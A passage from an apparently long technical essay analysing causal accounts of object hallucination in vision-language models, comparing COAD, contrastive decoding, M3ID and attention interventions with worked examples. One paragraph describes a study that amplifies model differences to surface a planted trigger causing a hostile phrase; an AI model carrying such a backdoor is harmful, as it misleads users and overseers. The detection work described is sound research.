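- $x$ influences no member of $Z$, directly or indirectly, and
- $Z$ blocks every path between $x$ and $y$ that has an arrow into $x$.

When both conditions hold, the café formula correctly gives $P(y \mid \text{do}(x))$ by averaging $P(y \mid x, z)$ over $z$ with the weights $P(z)$. Tan and colleagues' formula differs only in that it also conditions every probability on the image, so it averages over the objects that this image might contain rather than the objects in pictures generally.

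LaPlante and Perković (2023) study adjustment of this form in *Conditional Adjustment in a Markov Equivalence Class*. In their example, age and smoking both confound the effect of a treatment. To find the effect for people with a given smoking status, a researcher averages over the ages of people with that status. (Their letters are the reverse of Tan and colleagues', so the researcher holds $\mathbf{Z}$ fixed and averages over $\mathbf{S}$.) Their results require that the treatment does not affect the variables the researcher holds fixed.

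The image meets this requirement because captions don't alter it. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, give a case where the requirement fails. A doctor wants to know a drug's effect on recovery among patients who felt no pain after treatment. The drug may have affected the pain, so once the pain is known, the treatment can carry information about the confounder. Their formula therefore keeps $x$ in the weight.

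They also derive ordinary adjustment without the do-calculus, from two things that the intervention leaves unchanged. In the caption problem, these would be the probability that the picture contains a fork, which corresponds to Rule 3, and the way the next word depends on the objects and the earlier text, which corresponds to Rule 2. The derivation also tacitly assumes that setting a variable has no side effects. This could fail if, for instance, being forced to take a drug affects recovery differently from being assigned it.

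As in the café, ordinary conditioning differs only in the weight, which is $P(z \mid S, x)$ in place of $P(z \mid S)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(z \mid S, x) = P(z \mid S) \times \frac{P(x \mid S, z)}{P(x \mid S)}$$

The fraction is the probability of the text if the objects are $z$, divided by its overall probability for this image. We multiply by this fraction when we condition on the text, but not when we intervene on it. The numerator is the same kind of factor that Ortega and colleagues drop when a model treats its own choice of box as an intervention.

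### The fork in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a photograph of a table is too blurred to show whether there is a fork on the table. Let $z = 1$ if a fork is present and $z = 0$ if not.

| Probability | Fork present | No fork |
|---|---|---|
| Of each case, given the image, $P(z \mid S)$ | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Of "knife" in the text so far, $P(\text{“knife”} \mid S, z)$ | 0.6 | 0.1 |
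| Of "fork" as the next word, $P(\text{“fork”} \mid S, \text{“knife”}, z)$ | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The text now contains "knife". Conditioning first updates the belief that there is a fork:

$$P(z = 1 \mid S, \text{“knife”}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.12}{0.20} = 0.6$$

and then uses the new belief to predict the next word:

$$P(\text{“fork”} \mid S, \text{“knife”}) = 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.32$$

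Intervening leaves the belief at 0.2:

$$P(\text{“fork”} \mid S, \text{do}(\text{“knife”})) = 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.14$$

It may help to imagine 100 equally blurred photographs, 20 of which contain a fork. The word "knife" appears in the captions of 12 photographs with a fork and 8 without one. Conditioning on "knife" considers only those 20 captioned photographs, 12 of which contain a fork. Intervening is like writing "knife" into all 100 captions, which leaves the number of photographs with a fork at 20 out of 100.

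The right prediction is 0.32 if people who could see the table wrote "knife" at the rates in the example, and 0.14 if "knife" got into the text independently of whether there was a fork. The second case applies to a model that has only the blurred photograph and is equally likely to write "knife" with or without a fork on the table. If that model used rates learned from people who could see the table, it would make the same mistake as the model that opens a box at random and predicts a prize.

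A lower probability doesn't help the model distinguish pictures with forks from pictures without them. Suppose that such a model has written "knife" for all 100 photographs. If it then mentions a fork with probability 0.32, it will do so in about 26 of the 80 pictures without one and about 6 of the 20 with one. With probability 0.14, the figures are about 11 and 3. In this example, intervening prevents more than half of the false mentions, but also the same share of the true ones.

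### What the derivation assumes

The do-calculus can show that a formula follows from a graph, but not that the graph is right. Pearl warns that observational data usually can't test a graph's causal assumptions. The formula for captions relies on four premises, and the do-calculus can't show whether real models satisfy them.

- The arrows are right, and so are the absences of arrows.
- Together with the image, $z$ blocks every back-door path from $x$ to $y$. Rule 2 depends on this. Another common cause of the earlier words and the next one, such as a caption writer's habits, could open a path that neither $S$ nor $z$ blocks.
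- The text $x$ does not cause $z$. Rule 3 depends on this. If there were an arrow $x \rightarrow z$, removing the arrows into $x$ would leave it in place, and $\text{do}(x)$ would have to stay in the weight.
- The conditional probabilities in the formula exist. $P(y \mid S, x, z)$ has a value only if the text $x$ can occur with that image and those objects.

The fork example illustrates the last premise. If nobody ever wrote "knife" about a table without a fork, we couldn't estimate how often "fork" follows "knife" for such tables. Conditioning wouldn't require that estimate, because it would give those tables a weight of zero, but intervening would give them a weight of 0.8. The two models with the unrecorded tables have the same problem. We couldn't tell them apart even with a full record of the tables, because "knife" never appears without a laid table.

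*Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) shows that the rules of the do-calculus can fail without some condition of this kind. The condition can be fairly weak for ordinary back-door adjustment. According to *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024), it is enough for $P(x \mid z)$ to be above zero, even if some combinations of values are impossible. The caption formula likewise requires $P(x \mid S, z)$ to be above zero for every $z$ that is possible given the image.

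A continuous variable typically has probability zero of taking any exact value. *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026) points out that an identification formula can then hold with probability one and still fail at particular values. This would matter if $z$ stood for a network's internal activations rather than a list of objects that are either present or absent.

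## A decoder built on the derivation: detected objects and two models

The formula for $P(y \mid S, \text{do}(x))$ uses two quantities: the probability of each set of objects given the image, and the probability of each next word given the image, the text and those objects. In COAD, Tan and colleagues get the first from an object detector and estimate the second by combining two versions of LLaVA, which requires an extra assumption unrelated to causation.

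### From a picture to the next word

The detector, RTMDet, takes only the image as input and runs once per image. It returns a vector with one number between 0 and 1 for each category of object it can detect. COAD treats each number as the probability that the image contains an object of that category. The pizza photograph's scores of 0.18 for a knife and 0.09 for a fork come from this vector.

The detector never receives the caption, so writing "knife" can't change its score of 0.09 for the fork. This is the only place where the intervention appears in the running program. No step removes an arrow from the causal graph, and both versions of LLaVA process the text so far as usual.

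The two versions are the original LLaVA-1.5-7B and a copy that Tan and colleagues finetuned to use the object vector as well. A small two-layer network, called a projector, converts the vector into the format of a word embedding, much as LLaVA's own projector does with image features. They trained the copy on a subset of LLaVA's instruction data with pictures from COCO, a large collection of photographs in which people have marked the objects. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small add-on matrices, so the two versions share most of their parameters. One pass through the data took about 16 hours on a machine with eight graphics cards.

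During this training, Tan and colleagues also added slight random noise to the embeddings of earlier words, with probability one half, to make the copy rely less on them. The noise has this effect whatever the causal graph looks like.

To write each word, the program runs the original model on the image and the text, and runs the finetuned model on the image, the text and the object vector. It combines the two sets of scores, samples a word and appends it to the text that both models receive at the next step. For the pizza photograph, the caption mentions a person with nail polish cutting a pizza but does not mention cutlery.

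The object vector $z$ can't contain any information about the nail polish, because the categories in the published examples all come from COCO's list of 80, which has no entry for it. The derivation requires $z$ to help block the back-door paths, but $z$ can't do that for objects outside the list. Tan and colleagues suggest open-vocabulary detectors as a future improvement.

### Averaging over the possible objects

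The formula sums over every possible set of objects. With 80 categories there are about $10^{24}$ sets, so Tan and colleagues offer two approximations. The first samples lists of objects, including each object with the probability the detector gave it, then runs the finetuned model once per list and averages the predictions. The second feeds the detector's probabilities directly into the finetuned model and runs it once. They use the second in all their experiments because it is faster.

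If the program draws each object separately, the random lists don't quite follow $P(z \mid S)$, because real objects such as knives and forks tend to appear together. For the pizza photograph, only 0.18 × 0.09, or 1.6%, of the lists contain both a knife and a fork.

Feeding in the probabilities is a bigger departure, because a model can still use the text to infer things about objects that the vector leaves uncertain. In the blurred photograph from the previous section, a fork was present with probability 0.2, and intervening gave "fork" a probability of 0.14 as the next word. Suppose a model trains on captions of many such photographs, each with the number 0.2 attached. If it fits these captions well, it will give "fork" a probability of 0.32 after "knife", the same as conditioning does, because the people who wrote "knife" could see the table.

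The same holds in general, because the detector computes its vector from the image. In principle, a model that already has the image gains no new information from the vector, and the best possible fit to the training captions is still $P(y \mid S, x)$. In practice the vector may well help, since a specialised detector can pick up things that LLaVA's image encoder misses. But even with this better information about the image, the model can still treat "knife" as evidence.

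To follow the formula, the copy would have to learn from the true list of objects in each picture, which COCO's annotations largely supply. The program could then draw definite lists from the detector when it writes a caption. Drawing those lists without changing the training wouldn't fix the problem, because the copy learned from the detector's vectors.

### An ideal model hidden in the finetuned one

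The other quantity in the formula is the probability of the next word given the image, the text and the objects. Tan and colleagues want this from an ideal model, which they call the oracle. No such model exists, so they try to infer its predictions from the two models they have.

They assume that the finetuned model is a mixture. At each step it writes the oracle's word with probability $\gamma$ and the original model's word with probability $1 - \gamma$. They draw $\gamma$ from a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$. Only its mean, $m = \gamma_a / (\gamma_a + \gamma_b)$, affects the result, so any other distribution with the same mean would do as well. Writing $P_*$, $P_f$ and $P_p$ for the predictions of the oracle, the finetuned model and the original (pretrained) model,

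$$P_f = m\,P_* + (1 - m)\,P_p$$

Solving for the oracle gives

$$P_* = \frac{1}{m}\,P_f - \frac{1 - m}{m}\,P_p = (1 + \alpha)\,P_f - \alpha\,P_p, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\gamma_b}{\gamma_a}$$

Putting this into the causal formula produces the expression on which COAD is based:

$$P(y_* \mid S, \text{do}(x)) = (1 + \alpha) \sum_z P(z \mid S)\,P_f(y \mid S, x, z) - \alpha\,P_p(y \mid S, x)$$

There is no sum in the last term because the original model doesn't use $z$.

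Tan and colleagues call the mixture a natural assumption, since the copy started as the original model and training moved it towards better answers. It is therefore reasonable to place the copy somewhere between the original and the ideal. But a mixture is a much more specific claim, with consequences that anyone with both models could check.

For captions they set $\alpha$ to 1.5, which makes $m$ equal to 0.4. The finetuned model would then write the original model's word 60% of the time. If the original model gives "fork" a probability of 0.30, the finetuned model must give it at least 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18, however well the training went. Suppose that the training worked better than that and brought "fork" down to 0.10. The oracle's probability would be

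$$2.5 \times 0.10 - 1.5 \times 0.30 = -0.20$$

which is impossible. The formula can fail in the other direction too. If finetuning raised a word from 0.30 to 0.70, the oracle would have to give it a probability of 1.30. So the assumption breaks down just where finetuning has changed the model's predictions most, and those are the cases that matter for removing invented objects.

For yes/no questions about whether an object is present, Tan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, which implies an oracle weight of about 0.91, compared with 0.4 for captions from the same finetuned model. These two settings contradict their causal model, in which the distribution of $\gamma$ is the same for every task. The copy may be closer to ideal when it only has to answer yes or no, but the causal model doesn't allow for that. It seems simpler to treat $\alpha$ as the strength of the correction, with a different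 best value for each task.

### Combining logits instead of probabilities

The program doesn't actually subtract probabilities. Tan and colleagues found it more effective to combine the models' raw scores, the logits. If $\ell_f$ and $\ell_p$ are the logits of the two models, COAD computes

$$\text{softmax}\left[(1 + \alpha)\,\ell_f - \alpha\,\ell_p\right] \;\propto\; P_f \left(\frac{P_f}{P_p}\right)^{\alpha}$$

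The right-hand side follows because adding logits multiplies probabilities. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives the same product for an earlier decoder of this type. The product can't be negative. For the fork, it is 0.10 × (1/3)$^{1.5}$, or about 0.019, before the program rescales all the values to add up to 1.

The logits cause a different problem with rare words. In this invented example, there are three candidates for the next word and $\alpha$ is 1.5.

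| Next word | Original model | Finetuned model | Combining probabilities | Combining logits | Combining logits, with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plate | 69.9% | 88% | 115.15% | 40.7% | 98.5% |
| fork | 30% | 10% | −20% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| ladle | 0.1% | 2% | 4.85% | 58.6% | 0% |

Combining logits makes "fork" very unlikely, as intended. But finetuning made "ladle" twenty times as likely, and the formula raises that factor to the power 1.5, so "ladle" becomes the most likely word even though neither model ranks it first.

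The last column applies a remedy from Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. Before combining probabilities, their decoder discards every word whose probability in the main run is less than a tenth of the top word's. Here the threshold is 8.8%, which removes the ladle and keeps the fork. Tan and colleagues describe no such cut-off for COAD. The cut-off can reduce errors by itself. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, switched only the cut-off on and off in four similar decoders and found fewer invented objects with it on.

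Combining logits also replaces the mixture with another assumption. If we want the same algebra to recover an oracle, we have to suppose that

$$\ell_f = m\,\ell_* + (1 - m)\,\ell_p$$

This makes the finetuned model's probabilities a weighted geometric average of the other two (rescaled to add up to 1), whereas the mixture was an ordinary weighted average. An oracle of this kind always has valid probabilities. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove a similar relationship for models trained to maximise a reward with a penalty for moving away from their starting point. The ideal results for different penalties are all geometric mixtures of the starting model and any one of the trained models. A weight above 1 on the trained model corresponds to a smaller penalty, so COAD's weight of 2.5 would imitate training with the penalty divided by 2.5.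 The proof doesn't cover COAD, however, because its finetuned model learned from reference answers rather than from a reward with a penalty.

Work on text-only language models offers another account of contrastive decoding. The original form of the method subtracts a small model's scores from those of a larger model in the same family. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) show in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* that this amounts to extrapolating to a much larger, hypothetical model, provided that each word's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size. For example, subtracting 0.5 times the logits of a 70-million-parameter model from those of a 6.9-billion-parameter model would correspond to using a model with about 680 billion parameters. COAD's oracle has the same role as this hypothetical model.

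Chang and colleagues also give an example of how the straight line can mislead. The clues in a question point to bees, and the small model already gives that answer a high probability, but only the large model also gives weight to "invertebrates". Contrastive decoding then ranks "invertebrates" first because its score has grown more between the two models. Their own method estimates how each word's probability, rather than its logit, levels off as models get larger. COAD could similarly rank an object that both models recognize clearly below one that only the finetuned model has started to mention.

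### What COAD shares with contrastive decoding

The logit form of COAD is the same formula that Leng and colleagues had used in visual contrastive decoding. Their method runs one model twice, first on the image and then on a copy covered in random noise. The model relies more on its language prior when given the noisy copy. For a picture of a black banana, it scores "yellow" or "green" higher as the noise grows. Subtracting the second run's scores is meant to counteract this bias. Shi and colleagues do the same with text, omitting from the second run a document that the answer should draw on.

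*Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Classifier-Free Guidance* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced MARINE, the method most similar to COAD, two years before COAD. Like COAD, MARINE runs an object detector and combines the logits of two runs, both with the intact image. The prompt in one run names the detected objects. Both runs use the same model, and the method involves no training or do-calculus. In one of the paper's examples, MARINE sharply lowers the probability of mentioning a fork that isn't in the image.

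| Method | What the second run lacks | Weight on the first run | Weight on the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | a clear image | 2 | −1 |
| Shi and colleagues, summaries | the document | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Shi and colleagues, conflicts with what the model has memorised | the document or instruction | 2 | −1 |
| MARINE | the detected objects | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.3 |
| COAD, captions | the object vector and the finetuning | 2.5 | −1.5 |
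| COAD, yes/no questions | the object vector and the finetuning | 1.1 | −0.1 |

MARINE's recommended weights compromise between the two runs, while COAD goes beyond its better-informed run. Zhao and colleagues found that a weight of 1 could already make a model add irrelevant details and follow its instructions less closely. COAD may tolerate higher weights because finetuning taught its model how to use the object vector. Tan and colleagues also tried putting the object information in the prompt without finetuning, which they report was more sensitive to the detector's mistakes and less reliable for captions.

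Keeping the image intact is not unusual in itself. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) describes one variant that puts a misleading instruction in the second run's prompt and another that changes the computation inside the network. COAD is different from the others in the table because its two runs use different models, and this affects what the subtraction can achieve. Rearranging the formula makes this easier to see:

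$$(1 + \alpha)\,\ell_f - \alpha\,\ell_p = \ell_p + (1 + \alpha)\,(\ell_f - \ell_p)$$

COAD's scores for captions are therefore the original model's scores plus 2.5 times the change made by the finetuning and the object vector. Both runs contain the word "knife". If that word raises the score of "fork" by the same amount in both, the difference between the runs stays the same and COAD's scores keep the full increase. If "knife" raises the score 10% less in the finetuned model than in the original, it raises COAD's score 25% less. The subtraction can enlarge a reduction that the finetuned model has already learned, but it can't by itself remove the influence of the text.

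Chen and colleagues state the condition for success by comparing two words, a true one for an object in the picture and one for an invented object. Subtracting the second run helps the true word only if the first run raises its score, relative to the second, by more than it raises the invented word's score. Otherwise a larger $\alpha$ either changes nothing between the two words or favours the invented one. COAD therefore needs the finetuning and the object vector to favour the true word already.

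The formula also enlarges side effects of training. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Aranguri and McGrath, 2025) applies it to a single language model before and after training to find unwanted behaviour that is too rare to notice. One of the test models had learned to write a hostile phrase whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, it wrote the phrase about once in 5,000 answers normally and once in 50 with $\alpha$ set to 1.

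So if training on COAD's data also made the copy more likely to write shorter captions or leave out background objects, the decoder will exaggerate those tendencies too. One published example suggests this. LLaVA describes a bird on a plate with a half-eaten sandwich and mentions a bench nearby. COAD leaves out the bench, although the detector gave it a probability of 0.55. A general tendency to mention fewer things could explain that omission more easily than the object vector can.

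## The rival view: leave the text alone and intervene on the image or the attention

COAD is meant to stop "knife" from counting as evidence, but both of its runs contain the word. Rival methods leave the text alone and instead change or remove the picture, run the model again on the same words, and check what it still predicts. Suppose a model gives "fork" a probability of 30% after "a pizza with a knife and", whether it has the photograph or only a grey rectangle. On this view, the photograph contributed nothing to the word. The prediction came from the language prior, and the program can subtract it.

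This approach has considerable advantages. To compute the effect of $\text{do}(x)$, we need a causal graph, an object variable whose meaning is in dispute, and premises that the do-calculus can't check. But the image is an input, so anyone who runs the model can set it to whatever they like and observe the result without an identification formula. The methods also need no detector, and most need no training.

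### Subtraction as a causal effect

Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, worked out the causal version for systems that answer short questions about pictures. On one early test set, such a system could score well while ignoring the picture. Answering "tennis" to every question about sports was right about 40% of the time, and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a ..." was right about 90% of the time.

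In their graph the answer depends on the question $q$, the image $v$, and the knowledge $k$ that the system gets by combining the two. Stars mark missing inputs, and $Z$ is the score of an answer. The total effect (TE) of question and image, and the natural direct effect (NDE) of the question alone, are

$$\text{TE} = Z_{q,v,k} - Z_{q^*,v^*,k^*}, \qquad \text{NDE} = Z_{q,v^*,k^*} - Z_{q^*,v^*,k^*}$$

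Subtracting the second from the first leaves

$$\text{TE} - \text{NDE} = Z_{q,v,k} - Z_{q,v^*,k^*}$$

which is the score with the picture minus the score with only the question. "What color are the bananas?" favours "yellow" in both terms, so the difference contains only what the picture adds.

Niu and colleagues trained their system with a separate branch for the question. On VQA-CP, a test set whose common answers differ from those in training, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 49.7% for one standard design. On VQA v2, where training answers are a good guide, it went from 63.5% to 63.7%. A large gain where the prior misleads, with no loss where it doesn't, is about the best result supporters of this view could hope for. But Niu and colleagues also warned that part of the language prior is useful and the system should keep it, such as the knowledge that a "what color" question calls for a colour.

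Visual contrastive decoding applied the subtraction to general-purpose multimodal models in 2023. Leng and colleagues make the noisy copy $S'$ by repeatedly shrinking the pixel values slightly and adding random noise, until little of the original remains. They combine the scores of the two runs as COAD does, using $(1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid S, x) - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid S', x)$. With the noisy copies, models more often invented objects that are common in training photographs and objects that usually appear alongside those present. The decoder improved F1 by up to 7.4 points on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model finds. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* disputes that such methods reduce hallucination at all, and the dispute is about experimental controls.

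The difference between the two runs measures how replacing the noisy picture with the real one changes the model's prediction of the next word when the text stays the same. In causal terms, this is a controlled direct effect. It excludes the picture's indirect influence through the words the model has already written.

Later work has varied the second picture. *Mask What Matters* (2026), for example, removes the most salient visual evidence instead of blurring everything. *ClearSight* (2025) objects to the whole approach because the second run makes the model much slower and subtracting the language prior makes the text less coherent.

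### The image matters less as the caption grows

Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, remove the picture entirely. They measure how much the model depends on it by the Hellinger distance between the predictions with and without it,

$$H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

which is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. In LLaVA's captions this distance fell as the text grew, and invented objects became more frequent.

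Their decoder, M3ID, therefore subtracts more as the caption gets longer. It assumes that the model's log-probabilities are a mixture of those of an ideal model $\ell^*$, which never forgets the picture, and those of the model without the picture:

$$\ell(y \mid S, x) = \gamma_t\,\ell^* + (1 - \gamma_t)\,\ell(y \mid x), \qquad \gamma_t = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $t$ counts the tokens written so far. Solving for the ideal model gives

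$$\ell^* = \ell(y \mid S, x) + \frac{1 - \gamma_t}{\gamma_t}\left[\ell(y \mid S, x) - \ell(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the same algebra as the logit version of COAD's oracle, except that the oracle's share shrinks with every token. With M3ID's best setting, $\lambda = 0.02$, the weight on the difference is 0.2 after 10 tokens, 1 after about 35 and 6.4 after 100. M3ID makes no correction when the probability of the model's top token is above a set threshold, because some tokens, such as the one that follows "Peanut bu", are obvious without the image.

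With the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, M3ID reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 17.5% to 13.8% and raised the share of real objects mentioned from 53.3% to 55.1%. A version with a constant weight reduced the first figure to 14.8%, so most of that reduction comes from the subtraction itself rather than the growing weight.

Subtracting too much makes the captions worse. With $\lambda = 0.1$, they mentioned only 45.5% of the real objects, and invented objects appeared in 16.3% of captions. Favero and colleagues explain this with a picture of a man walking a dog on a leash. The man can be predicted from the word "leash" in the text-only run, so M3ID may leave him out. But the model presumably wrote "leash" because there was one in the picture, so the text-only prediction of the man also came indirectly from the image.

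In *CRoPS*, Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026) generalize this point. They found the same fall in dependence on the image and argue that removing the image late in a caption changes little, partly because visual information has already passed into the text. They therefore also remove the most important words, chosen by how much attention they receive, from a second run. Their method started from the image side but also intervenes on the text, though only in the run that it subtracts.

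Hu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Reliance in Text Generation*, also found that the prediction with the image drifts towards the prediction without it. They make the model more likely to stop writing when the two get close on words about visible things. Before that point, they divide the probability with the image by the probability without it. This is the same as subtracting log-probabilities, so it is contrastive decoding with weights of 1 and −1, although they present it as a different method. These weights cancel any increase that "knife" causes equally in both runs, while the weights of 2 and −1 in visual contrastive decoding keep it, as do COAD's weights.

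It is less clear why the dependence falls. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) attributes the fall to a fixed number of image tokens sharing the network's attention with a growing number of text tokens. If attention were split evenly across tokens, LLaVA-1.5, with 576 image tokens and a prompt of, say, 40, would give the image 94% of its attention at the start and 80% after 100 words. That decline seems too slow to explain much, and real attention is far from even. *Persistent Visual Memory* (2026) reports that attention to text grows and then levels off at almost a hundred times the attention to the image. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) found markedly more hallucination among the 30% of tokens with the least visual attention. However, this is an association, and *Remember-R1* (2026) cautions that attention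 is only a proxy for reliance on the image.

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) report evidence against length itself as the cause of hallucinations. They cropped pictures to about a third of their area, or put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details. Each change made invented objects appear earlier in the answer. They propose that the model runs out of real things to mention and keeps going.

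Zheng and colleagues also gave the models five different prompts for each picture. Only about 30% of the mentions of invented objects involved objects that appeared in just one of the five answers. The rest involved objects that recurred across prompts, which suggests that the picture itself often triggers the mistake. If so, subtracting a text-only run won't remove the mistake, because the picture raises the probability of the wrong word.

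### What subtraction does to the fork

The earlier example of the blurred photograph, which gives a fork a probability of 0.2, shows how far this is from $P(y \mid S, \text{do}(x))$. The subtraction requires the model's prediction from "knife" without a photograph, which depends on how common forks are in pictures generally. The table gives two invented cases, with $\alpha = 1$ and all words other than "fork" treated as one outcome.

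| Share of all pictures with a fork | "Fork" without the image | "Fork" with the image | After subtraction | Under $\text{do}(\text{“knife”})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 32% | 22% | 14% |
| 10% | 23% | 32% | 43% | 14% |

In the first case, the photograph makes a fork less likely than usual, and subtraction lowers the probability of "fork" further. In the second, the photograph is just as blurred and "knife" is just as misleading, but forks are rare in general. The photograph therefore makes a fork more likely than usual, and subtraction raises the probability of "fork" from 32% to 43%.

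Subtraction exaggerates the picture's contribution, in either direction. Intervening on the text removes what "knife" suggests about the picture and leaves the picture's contribution unchanged. The two methods can agree when the image contradicts the text, which is the case their designers usually have in mind. They give different results when the image is weak evidence for something that isn't there.

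### Replacing the attention maps

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, intervene inside the network. An attention map is a table of weights that set how much each token draws on the others. Their method, CausalMM, replaces the maps in the image encoder, the language model or both. They write this as $\text{do}(A = a^*)$. If $\ell_v$ and $\ell_l$ are the scores after replacing the maps in the encoder and in the language model, the full version uses

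$$\ell + \gamma\left[(\ell - \ell_v) + (\ell - \ell_l)\right]$$

with $\gamma$ as the strength of the correction. Suppose that three patches of a picture have attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. CausalMM can replace them in four ways:

- random: three unrelated random numbers
- uniform: the average, 0.33, for each patch
- reversed: each weight subtracted from the largest, which gives 0, 0.5 and 0.6 (plus an adjustable constant)
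- shuffled: the same weights on different patches, such as 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

Shuffling applies only to the image encoder, because word order matters in the language model. Random maps worked best.

Zhou, Yan and colleagues give the gain on VLind-Bench, which measures reliance on language priors, as up to 65.3% in one place and as 143.7 points over six indicators in another. They also report a gain of up to 164 points on MME, a benchmark with fourteen subtasks, and an average improvement of 5.37% on POPE. The table shows POPE accuracy for LLaVA-1.5, averaged over three image collections. Its rows differ in how the test picks the absent objects. AGLA is another decoding method.

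| Absent objects | Ordinary sampling | Visual contrastive decoding | CausalMM, both maps | AGLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 83.72% | 86.05% | 88.79% | 88.54% |
| Common objects | 79.73% | 81.52% | 85.06% | 85.14% |
| Usual companions of objects present | 76.02% | 77.84% | 80.36% | 81.13% |

CausalMM clearly outperforms visual contrastive decoding here and is about level with AGLA. When GPT-4o rated longer answers, the overall score rose only slightly, from 84.7 to 85.0.

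CausalMM holds the image and text fixed and measures the effect of the network's actual attention pattern compared with an uninformative one. The word "knife" is still in the text, so this isn't $\text{do}(x)$ either. Random attention also may not isolate a prior. The language model attends to image tokens as well as words, so scrambling its attention removes grammar and visual information together. CausalMM's causal graph doesn't account for this, since it has no arrow from the image tokens to the language model's attention.

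### Can fixed weights be a confounder?

CausalMM rests on the theoretical claim that "modality priors" $M$, the knowledge stored in the weights of the image encoder and the language model, confound the attention $A$ and the output $O$. Because the priors affect both, there is a back-door path $A \leftarrow M \rightarrow O$. Zhou, Yan and colleagues apply the usual adjustment, averaging $P(o \mid a, m)$ over the possible priors.

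In one trained network, however, the weights don't change from one picture to the next. $M$ has a single value with probability 1, so the average is just $P(o \mid a)$. If the café were in a place where it is always 5°C, the temperature would still affect sales of hot drinks and ice cream, but it couldn't make them rise and fall together.

One way to let the priors vary is to compare many networks trained on different data. Networks that attend less to the image might also give more stereotyped answers, and differences in their weights would then confound the relationship between attention and output. But CausalMM compares one network with itself, so the weights don't vary.

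The other is that the weights are fixed but the associations they produce depend on the input. A question about bananas brings out "yellow", and one about the sky brings out "blue". A prior in this sense does vary and could influence both attention and output. But the text causes it, so the graph would need an arrow from the text to the prior, and it has none. CausalMM's two runs also have the same input, so this kind of prior is the same in both.

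CausalMM doesn't need the adjustment. In ordinary use, a network's input and weights determine its attention, so observation can't show the effect of a random attention map. CausalMM inserts a random map and runs the network. This is an experiment, and the difference in scores is a causal effect of attention. The decoder never sums over priors or otherwise relies on the confounding account, and the results neither support nor undermine that account.

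Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) present a method called Owl in *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*. In their graph, language priors reach the output only through attention, whereas CausalMM's graph also has a direct arrow from the priors to the output. The direct arrow seems right, because a network's weights take part in every computation, not just attention.

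The one new part of Owl's mechanism is that both runs keep the image. One run strengthens attention to the image and weakens attention to the text, the other does the reverse, and the program subtracts the second from the first. The adjustment is stronger in layers where the image gets unusually little attention compared with the text. Yu and colleagues also found that strengthening visual attention alone reduced hallucination but shortened the output, so some of the benefit may come from mentioning fewer things. *CausalLens*, from 2026, needs only one run. It identifies attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention) that respond reliably to the image and adjusts their contribution in the middle layers.

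### Where in the network the image still matters

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, tested how the choice of layer affects an intervention. They deleted the visual contribution one layer at a time, scaled every edit to the same size, and measured how much the final prediction changed. In all six models they tested, early edits had much larger effects than late ones. The effect dropped at layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and at layer 40 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

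They chose each boundary on 48 questions and compared the two sides on 72 others. Edits before the boundary had 14 to 26 times the effect of edits after it. A large ratio is unsurprising, because their rule puts the boundary where the effect has fallen below a tenth of its peak, and a smooth decline could satisfy that rule as well as a sudden drop. Either way, edits work better before the boundary, which fits CausalMM's finding that replacing attention works best in shallow to middle layers.

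The model's answer can still develop after the boundary, so a settled answer doesn't fully explain why the edit loses its effect there. In one example, two models still attended to a bowl in late layers, where edits generally had little effect. This is another reason not to treat attention to the image as a measure of the image's influence.

### When the surviving preference is right

The same work contains the most direct test of subtraction. Zhou, Hu and colleagues gave models pairs of competing claims about a picture, such as "the bus is yellow" and "the bus is red". For each claim $c$ they computed how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no":

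$$M(c) = \log p(\text{Yes} \mid S, c) - \log p(\text{No} \mid S, c)$$

They computed it again after replacing the visual tokens with an average, which gives $M_{\text{cf}}(c)$, and subtracted to get $G(c) = M(c) - M_{\text{cf}}(c)$. If $\Delta$ stands for the score of one claim minus the score of the other, then

$$\Delta G = \Delta M - \Delta M_{\text{cf}}$$

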